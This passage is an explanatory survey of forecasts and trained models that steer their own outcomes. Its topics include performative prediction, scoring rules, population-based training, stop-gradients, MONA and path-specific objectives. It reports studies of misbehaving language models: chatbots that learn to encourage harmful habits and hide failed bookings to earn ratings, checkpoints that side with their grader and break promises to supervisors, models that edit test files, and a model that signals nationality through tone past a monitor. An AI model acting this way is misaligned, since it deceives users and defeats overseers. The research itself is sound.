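Shares remove the expert's reward for getting B launched. They don't correct the error in the last row, where the expert greatly overrates B, because the company rightly launches A anyway. The error loses the company money if it uses the forecast again. Suppose A's supplier goes bankrupt and the company can either launch B or save its money, which is worth 3. It then launches B, expecting 5, but gets 1 on average.

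The forecast for A can be wrong too. An expert who says that A will return exactly 6 earns as much as one who correctly says that it has a 60% chance of returning 10. Both forecasts lead to the same launch decision, but a finance department that relied on the first would set aside nothing for a failure.

Using several experts creates further restrictions. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, no expert can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, which rules out betting against it. The principal also cannot pay experts the way prediction markets do, according to how much their reports change the principal's mind.

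### Testing the other options

To check forecasts for every action, the principal has to take every action some of the time. In the method of Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues (2014), the principal picks an action at random, giving each one some chance, and divides the expert's score by the probability of the action taken. If the company launches A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, it scores the forecast for B in one case out of 20, but that score counts 20 times as much. On average, the expert has the same incentive as if the company tested both products every time. The health programme's off-policy estimates weighted rare calls in the same way. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses such scores to train learning agents.

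Launching B 5% of the time costs the company 0.25 per decision on average, and the large weights make the expert's pay erratic. The company also has to launch B occasionally even after honest forecasts show that A is better. Oesterheld and Conitzer study principals who can't or won't commit to doing so.

Another remedy, proposed by Hudson, is to make experts compete. Two or more experts forecast every action, and the principal considers only the most favourable forecast for each. One expert's gain is another's loss, so experts can't all profit from a predictable action. Hudson proves that the principal chooses the best action in every equilibrium, where no expert can gain by changing only their own report. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) adds other options, such as scoring forecasts on proxy outcomes. It treats all these remedies as ways to stop the expert's report from determining which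 evidence the principal sees.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the product example, A's chance of success was 60% whatever the expert said. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the term performative prediction for cases where the forecast changes the outcome itself. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

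Suppose, for example, that a borrower has a 10% risk of default if the bank predicts no risk, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a point to the real risk. A prediction of 10% then produces a real risk of 15%. If the bank retrains on the new data and predicts 15%, the real risk becomes 17.5%. With further retraining, the predictions approach a stable point at 20%, where the predicted and real risks are equal. A forecast that matches the probability it produces is called self-consistent.

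The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts inevitably invalidate themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954 by proving that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

The optimal point is the forecast with the lowest loss once the world has responded to it. For this borrower, it is 0%. The honest forecast of 20% has an average squared error of 0.16. Predicting 0% lowers the real risk to 10% and the error to 0.10. The forecast is false, but it scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable. The same calculation for two riskier borrowers gives very different results:

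| Real risk if the bank predicts 0% | Self-consistent forecast | Squared error | Optimal forecast | Real risk it produces | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.16 | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 26% | 52% | 0.25 | 100% | 76% | 0.24 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.16 | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

In the second row, an accuracy score rewards the forecaster for turning a borrower with roughly even odds of defaulting into one who will probably default. Training for accuracy can therefore reward steering even when the loss includes no preferred outcome.

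Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate a new model's gain on existing data, which they call learning, from its gain from steering. If the bank changes the first borrower's forecast from 20% to 0%, the error on existing data rises from 0.16 to 0.20. The borrower's lower risk then reduces the error by 0.10, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

### How far forecasts can stray

Write α for the amount by which the real probability *q* changes when the forecast *p* changes by 1, so α is ½ for the bank. The slope of the expected squared error is

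2(*p* − *q*) − α(2*p* − 1)

Gradient descent moves against this slope. The first part pulls the forecast towards the real probability, and the second pushes it away from 50%. They balance when

*p* − *q* = α(*p* − ½)

The forecast can therefore be wrong by at most α/2, which is 25 percentage points for the bank. The second borrower's forecast is nearly that far off, at 100% when the real risk is 76%. Weaker influence gives smaller errors. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with α set to 0.2, the self-consistent forecast could be 75%, while the optimal forecast is 83% and produces a real probability of 77%.

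Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in every case. For almost any smooth relationship between forecasts and outcomes, the forecast with the highest expected score isn't self-consistent unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic score. On average, the reported probabilities were a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast.

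With two outcomes, the principal can make the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit. The method uses a scoring rule whose stakes rise exponentially with the forecast probability, so the penalty for a false forecast grows quickly enough to always outweigh most of the gain from steering. However, when α is ½, an exponential rule that limits the error to one percentage point penalizes a small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They warn that a model trained this way may be much worse at predicting probabilities near 50%.

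With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest error a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence. The proof considers the score an honest forecaster would expect at each set of probabilities. With three outcomes, there are curves along which the forecast can change while this expected score stays the same. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world in which moving the forecast along such a curve shifts the real probabilities toward ones where an honest forecaster would expect a higher score. Under any rule, they can find a curve where the gain from this shift exceeds the penalty for the resulting error in the forecast.

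Some situations also have several self-consistent forecasts. In an example about a newspaper that predicts bank runs, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, because readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. The expected quadratic score is 0.82 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.52 for the 60% forecast, so an honest forecast that causes a run can score as well as one that helps prevent it.

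### Forecasting each decision separately

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), suggests that the bank could predict the risk of default separately for each interest rate. The forecast then includes the rate's effect, so that effect no longer makes the forecast wrong.

In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2023) develop this idea into a way to separate forecasting outcomes from steering them. They assume that the model affects a person's outcome only through the decision about that person, and doesn't change the person's characteristics. Their predictor estimates the probability of a good outcome for every combination of person and decision. The decision maker then chooses a loss, which can reward accurate forecasts, good outcomes or a mixture of the two, and uses the same predictor to calculate the best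 decision under that loss.

Training a predictor for accuracy alone may not make it useful. Suppose half of a school's students benefit from tutoring and half from a lighter timetable. The right support gives a student a 70% chance of graduating, and the wrong support gives 30%. A standard logistic regression with separate effects for the type of student and the type of support predicts 50% for everyone, because neither is related to graduation on its own, so the school can't use the predictions to choose anyone's support.

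Kim and Perdomo instead require the predictor to estimate average losses correctly, for every loss in a chosen family. The estimates must be right to within ε for each rule in a benchmark set and for the rule that the predictor itself recommends. The guarantee then takes three steps:

1. The recommended rule's real loss is at most its predicted loss plus ε.
2. Its predicted loss is no higher than any benchmark rule's, because it is the best rule according to the predictor.
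3. The benchmark rule's predicted loss is at most its real loss plus ε.

The recommended rule is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best benchmark rule. Kim and Perdomo call such a predictor a performative omnipredictor. It extends the omnipredictors that serve many users of a classifier to settings where decisions change outcomes. They build it by repeatedly finding a loss and a rule for which the estimate is wrong, then correcting the predictor.

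This method needs data from randomly assigned decisions, for the same reason the product launches were random. Forecasts don't affect decisions during data collection, so a forecaster can't improve its score by making a false forecast that changes the outcome. Steering happens later, through a loss the decision maker chose openly.

The assumption about decisions is restrictive. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that schools have limited resources, so supporting one student can leave less for another. The method also doesn't allow for borrowers changing their finances to get a better score. It would fail if students who saw a low forecast lost confidence and did worse regardless of the support they received. Kim and Perdomo's results also cover only outcomes with two possible values.

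### Self-fulfilling forecasts in practice

A medical forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts or help prevent it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give an example of each in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the forecast. If a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital, extra care may prevent the return and make a useful forecast look wrong. Measured accuracy can therefore overstate the first model's value and understate the second's.

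Retraining can make both errors worse. The first model learns that similar patients usually die, and the second learns that similar patients are at low risk, even though some may not get the extra care next time. Randomly assigning treatment would help separate its effect from the patient's underlying risk, but Fybish and Susnjak note that withholding recommended care to collect data raises ethical problems.

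Researchers have much less evidence about how strongly deployed models influence their data. Measuring this directly would mean deploying many models and recording how people respond to each. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset collected this way. Researchers instead use synthetic data or add a simulated response to real records. They can compare training methods this way, but they can't establish how large α is for a bank or a hospital.

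### Networks that don't reason about payment

The theorems about misreporting assume an expert who chooses the forecast with the highest expected score. A trained network may produce forecasts without evaluating their scores, so whether the theorems apply to it depends on how training changes its forecasts.

In ordinary accuracy training, the program records an outcome, treats it as a fixed number and calculates how the squared error would change if the forecast changed. On average, this gives 2(*p* − *q*), the first part of the slope given earlier, and omits the part that rewards steering. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such training can therefore settle on self-consistent forecasts, but it may also fail to converge. For the first borrower, it would move the forecast towards 20%, not 0%.

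Policy-gradient training includes both parts, because it makes forecasts more likely if they scored well after the world responded. Selection by engineers can have the same effect. Suppose a company tests two forecasting networks on its product launches and keeps the one with the better live score. One underrates A, so the company launches B and the network scores 0.82. The other is honest and scores 0.52. The company keeps the first, even if neither network represents the company's decision. The misreporting theorems are therefore a reasonable guide to networks trained or selected on live scores, as long as the process tries enough different forecasts to find ones that score well by steering the decision. They are a poor guide to networks trained only by ordinary gradient descent on recorded outcomes.

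The limit on what outcome payments can elicit applies even if the network doesn't search for a better score. If a network's only reward is the company's return, its reward is the same whether it forecasts 10% or 50% for B, as long as the company launches A. Training then has no signal to correct the false forecast. The route planner had the same problem when many cost predictions led to the same route.

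Self-consistent forecasts can still do harm. In the bank-run example, a newspaper that repeatedly retrains its model ends up predicting 10% if its first forecast is below 60%, and 90% if it is above. Both final forecasts are accurate, and the newspaper can reach either one without trying to influence the outcome. To avoid the run, it would have to control the starting forecast or include the bank's survival in the training loss.

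## Experiments on learners that change their own future inputs

If a company tests several versions of a component and keeps whichever scores best in use, it can end up with one that steers its own future inputs, even if it trained every version only for short-term results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) produced this effect in small artificial environments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve a learner's score but the training method doesn't lead the learner to it. Changing the training method can then reveal the incentive, even if the scoring method stays the same.

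### A sacrifice that pays off one step later

In their main test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
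| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step, but in the long run a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0.

Krueger and colleagues trained learners by policy gradient with the weight on future rewards set to zero. Such a learner should defect because it ignores the later benefit of cooperating, and almost all did. Defecting is the intended behaviour, because cooperating represents any output that improves later scores by changing the learner's situation.

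The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which engineers often use to tune learning rates. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated, even though each learner's own training was still based only on immediate rewards.

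This happened even when the outer loop replaced learners after every step and compared only their latest rewards. A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting gets 0.5 once and −0.5 at every later step, while one that keeps cooperating gets 0 at each step. The latest reward partly depends on earlier choices, so selecting on it can favour cooperation.

The incentive can also appear without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If previous choices were evenly mixed, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But learners tend to repeat their choices, so most cooperation follows cooperation and most defection follows defection, which can make the two estimates nearly equal. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner mostly cooperated. Krueger and colleagues chose special starting conditions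 to get this result; without them, the learner always defected.

In a second test, the learner predicted two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But if it predicted above 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error on average, but makes the next step easier. Ordinary gradient descent kept the predictions near zero, while population-based training often pushed the second one above 0.5.

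Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner in that copy, a competitor. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

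### Changing the readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender predicts which article a reader will click on. Readers who like what they see return more often, and seeing a topic always increases their interest in it. The recommender can therefore become more accurate because it has learned to predict better or because its readers have become more predictable.

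They trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without an outer loop that selected the most accurate ones every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster. Better predictions alone didn't explain the faster change, because among equally accurate recommenders, those trained with the outer loop caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it.

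The simulation assumes that recommendations change readers, so it can't show how much real news services change their readers. It does show that selecting for accuracy can amplify the change. This result also required the mix of readers to change faster than the readers' interests.

Context swapping failed here. Readers changed differently in each copy of the news service, so the best recommendations differed each time a recommender was moved to another copy. Without an outer loop, swapping mainly slowed learning. With one, it had no clear effect on the changes in readers.

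### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to manipulate the people whose approval they are trained on. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. Training then made replies from the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and those from the lowest-rated sixteenth less likely.

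| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

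These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In the first experiments, every user rewarded them, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

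The users' profiles described the manipulable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the only difference was that they liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, half of the users were manipulable and both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with the others.

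Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's results on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which made the model look safer than it was. These tests also showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

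The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Four versions of this filter reduced some harmful behaviour, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to nudge users away from booking instead. The filter often missed this, although its instructions described hiding an error as deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones.

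The risky-choice setting most closely matches a component trained on downstream decisions. The model's advice influences the user's choice, the choice leads to an outcome, and the outcome affects the user's later ratings. In the therapy and politics settings, users rate the reply itself, so the model can score well without changing any decision. The booking setting mixes the two, because the model can either hide the error or change the user's mind about booking.

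Unlike the news service, the model talked to new users in every conversation, so its advice didn't change which users it would talk to later. The simulation also ensured that users enjoyed the risks they took. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to earn approval this way when the opportunity exists, but not how often real users provide that opportunity. Models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. Extending conversations from one or two turns to ten made training unstable and didn't increase harmful behaviour much.

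### Later checkpoints side with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reinforcement learning made a larger model, OpenAI's o3, more inclined to do whatever it believed would be rewarded by its grader, the program that scores its answers. The study used four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of one training run without safety training.

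A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave alike when the grader rewards what users prefer. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If each copy uses the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

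Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
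|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents. The documents about honesty therefore improved its behavior, but only by changing its prediction of what the grader would reward.

Training on cheating had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files responded much more to the grader's supposed preferences. In one test of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and for another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Højmark and colleagues also describe Anthropic's finding that interfering with Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

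These results show that some models choose outputs according to what they expect to be rewarded. They don't show steering, because the models in the o3 tests didn't change the grader, the tasks they would get later or their future training data. A model that pursues reward might also steer if it expected that to increase its reward, but the tests didn't measure this. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was less clear in two of the four main coding tests.

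### Cutting the gradient

One way to prevent steering is to leave the component's influence on outcomes out of the gradient. Suppose a navigation service sends a share *x* of its drivers down the second of two roads. The first road always costs 1, and the second costs *c* = 0.5 + *x* because traffic slows it down. The average cost is (1 − *x*) + *xc*, and its slope is

(*c* − 1) + *x* · d*c*/d*x*

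The first part is the effect of moving drivers while costs stay at their present values, and the second is the effect of changing the costs. A stop-gradient operation can drop the second part by treating *c* as a fixed number. The service still learns from decisions, but its training signal leaves out its influence on traffic.

The influence is useful here. With the full gradient, the service sends a quarter of drivers down the second road, and the average cost is 0.94. If the gradient is cut, the service keeps sending more drivers that way until both roads cost 1, which raises the average to 1. Cutting the gradient at the decision itself would remove the whole decision loss, leaving only ordinary accuracy training.

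Ordinary accuracy training ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome when computing gradients, which is why it can settle on self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that repeated small training steps lead to a nearby self-consistent forecast if the outcome responds weakly enough to the forecast. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, discusses the same method for an AI whose predictions can influence the world. The resulting forecast scores worse than one that steers the outcome could.

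This method doesn't protect against selection between whole learners. Krueger and colleagues' learners already got no credit for later rewards, but population-based training brought back the incentive to change their future inputs.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar cut to language models that work in several steps. Each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks for the rest of the task. Later results don't change the reward for earlier steps.

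In one test of MONA, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the right decision every time, while cash flow does so 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality. The model's score was lower, but it was about as high as possible without that information.

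MONA's measured score was also lower in a programming experiment, where the model first wrote tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write tests that almost any program could pass, but the programs it wrote under MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests. MONA's main drawback is that a model can't learn a good plan whose early steps look useless to the overseer. It also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test answers.

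### Scoring on outcomes the component didn't affect

Engineers can also score the component on recorded outcomes, which it can no longer change. But like the travel-time records in the first section, this data may be incomplete, or an earlier version of the component may have influenced it.

Counterfactual scoring instead uses the outcome that would have followed a fixed decision. A bank could score each forecast on whether the borrower would have defaulted at a standard interest rate, such as the rate for a predicted risk of zero. For the first borrower in the previous section, the risk at that rate is 10% whatever the bank forecasts, so the forecaster can't improve its score by steering the outcome, and the best forecast is 10%. But if the bank sets the interest rate according to this forecast, the real risk is 15%. The forecast is correct for the standard rate but too low for the rate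 the borrower pays. The bank also needs to know what happens at the standard rate, either from a good model or by charging that rate to some borrowers at random.

Freezing the decision maker prevents it from adapting to the component, but a component scored on the resulting outcomes can still learn to influence it. In the experiment with the loan applications, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained the rewriting model on a frozen model's decisions. The rewriting model still learned to signal nationality through its tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the signal. The retriever and critic trained with frozen language models in an earlier section could, in principle, also learn to influence those models.

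### Removing credit for one route

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove credit only for effects that pass through a chosen part of the world, such as people's preferences. Write *Z* for that part, *a* for the action being scored and *ā* for a default action. The ordinary objective is the total reward *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), where *Z*(*a*) is the state of that part after action *a*. The path-specific objective is

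*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) − *U*(*ā*, *Z*(*ā*))

Both terms hold *Z* at the value it would have had under the default action. The second term is the same for every *a*, so it doesn't affect which action is best. To estimate *Z*(*ā*), engineers can simulate a default policy, assume a rule for how *Z* normally changes or keep *Z* at its present value.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1, and the short path earns 10 but has a person standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. It gives up 9 points of reward to avoid using the person's position as a means to its goal. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

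The method had a much smaller downside in Krueger and colleagues' news service, where it removed credit for changing readers' interests but still let the service earn loyalty. Over 100 runs, three versions of the objective slowed the change in interests with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Context swapping slowed the change at first but eventually increased it, because the recommenders became more accurate.

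Readers' interests still changed under the path-specific objective. In this simulation, readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations had some effect. An accurate recommender shows each reader the same topics more often, which changes their interests faster even when training doesn't reward that change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore recommend the method only for parts of the world that are stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm.

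The method also requires engineers to decide which effects are off limits and to know how they arise. When effects develop over several steps, experiments alone generally can't separate the permitted part from the forbidden part. Engineers can separate them in a simulator, but a real news service would need a reliable model of how its readers' interests would have developed if it had shown them something else.
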